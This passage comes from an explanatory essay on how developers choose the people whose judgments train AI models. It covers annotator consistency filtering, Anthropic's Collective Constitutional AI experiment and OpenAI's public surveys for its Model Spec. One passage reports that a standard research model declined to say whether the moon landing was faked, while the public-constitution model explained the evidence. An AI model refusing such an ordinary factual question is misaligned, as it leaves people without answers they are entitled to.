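Those counts fit the headline figure of 18.6% in two ways. If the test covered about 91 requests, 17 is close to that share of them. If it covered about 150, the figure combines both counts, and keeping only the consistent people changed about 11% of verdicts. Either way, keeping a random half of the annotators would presumably have changed some close verdicts too, but the researchers don't report how many.

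The measure can also penalize careful judgment. Someone who thinks every question about self-harm is dangerous will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes questions about avoiding risks from requests for methods. This may help explain why the consistent half gave the higher harm ratings. A developer who removed the other half might be removing people who judge case by case and keeping those who treat a whole topic as dangerous.

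Some of the inconsistency was clearly real, since one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Across three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. But they leave open whether filtering people by consistency would produce a better reward model.

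### Asking the public for principles

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, replaces some human comparisons with AI ones. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better. Those choices train the system much as annotators' choices would.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools did not let them match on race. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

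Participants used Polis, the online discussion tool described earlier, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas that could not be implemented through training, which left 275 statements.

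Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72, a threshold they chose so that the result would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution had.

The scoring required more than majority support, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 86% of all voters would support it, but its score of 0.67 would exclude it. The smaller group could block a principle, although it could not add one that the larger group opposed. The method thus started with a fairly representative sample but discarded most of what people disagreed about.

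About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. To test the effect of these differences, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found the two about equally helpful, and the standard model scored slightly higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning 53 of 100 comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

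The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, and one that withholds its opinions will not match anyone's. Judging the project by how closely the model matched public opinion would therefore have lowered its score for behavior the public wanted.

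This experiment seems to be the closest any developer has come to publishing what a different set of people would have produced. But it changed only the source of the principles, and both models learned helpfulness from the same human judgments. Both were also research models, not the Claude that customers were using.

### What OpenAI did with the answers

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of the survey's respondents lived in the United States, and all respondents had to be able to read English.

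Each participant reviewed five to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. They ranked four responses to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four to reflect different opinions, so participants were less likely to have to choose among near-identical answers.

An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of responses, random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. The model had also learned from human preferences during its own training, so its agreement with participants may be partly due to that training rather than to the Model Spec.

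Researchers and an AI system drafted changes to address the biggest gaps. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and set some aside as impractical or wrong in principle. The reviewers considered only preferences that participants widely shared, and were less willing to change the highest-ranking rules.

OpenAI reasonably argues against simply following the results, because people who judge one response at a time may not think about risks that appear only at scale, such as mass political manipulation. But this means the participants supplied evidence without having any authority over the outcome. OpenAI also did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

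### From labelers to authors

Developers now disclose much less about ordinary annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have published, describes InstructGPT's contractors in detail but found no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it.

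According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist companies. A relatively small contract might cost $500,000 and last six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches, while they and the workers are still deciding what the data should look like. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, developers have to book people weeks ahead. Some products also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. If a developer trains on those choices, its annotators are the users who chose to respond.

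Many new teams avoid these costs by using AI feedback. When that feedback follows written principles, choosing whose judgments train the AI partly means choosing who writes the principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the document and that dozens have written parts of it. Public feedback has also led to many changes, but OpenAI staff from several departments approve the final version.

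As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues, written principles have an advantage over the unexplained choices of crowd workers because outsiders can read the principles and object. But written principles also concentrate influence, since someone who adds an odd sentence to a constitution may affect thousands of AI judgments, while an InstructGPT contractor who made an odd choice affected one set of rankings.

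The results also depend on the AI model that applies the principles. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, but controlling finer details of behavior required more specific ones. If a principle calls for the more objective answer, the model applies a standard of objectivity that it learned partly from earlier annotators. A developer could therefore replace its annotators with AI and still rely on the tastes of people it hired years ago.

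Developers who use AI feedback therefore face the same choice among the three aims. They could have the rules written by people who mirror the public, people whose knowledge would improve the rules most, or people who hold opposing views. A committee of employees may know a great deal about how models fail, but it is unlikely to mirror the public or include the full range of opinion.

No developer appears to have published a model trained on the judgments of applicants it rejected. To test how much its selection matters, a developer could have some rejected applicants judge the same comparisons as the people it hired, train a second reward model on their answers, and measure how often the two models rank responses differently. This would not be very expensive. OpenAI paid people who hadn't taken its screening test to evaluate InstructGPT, but it did not use their judgments for training.
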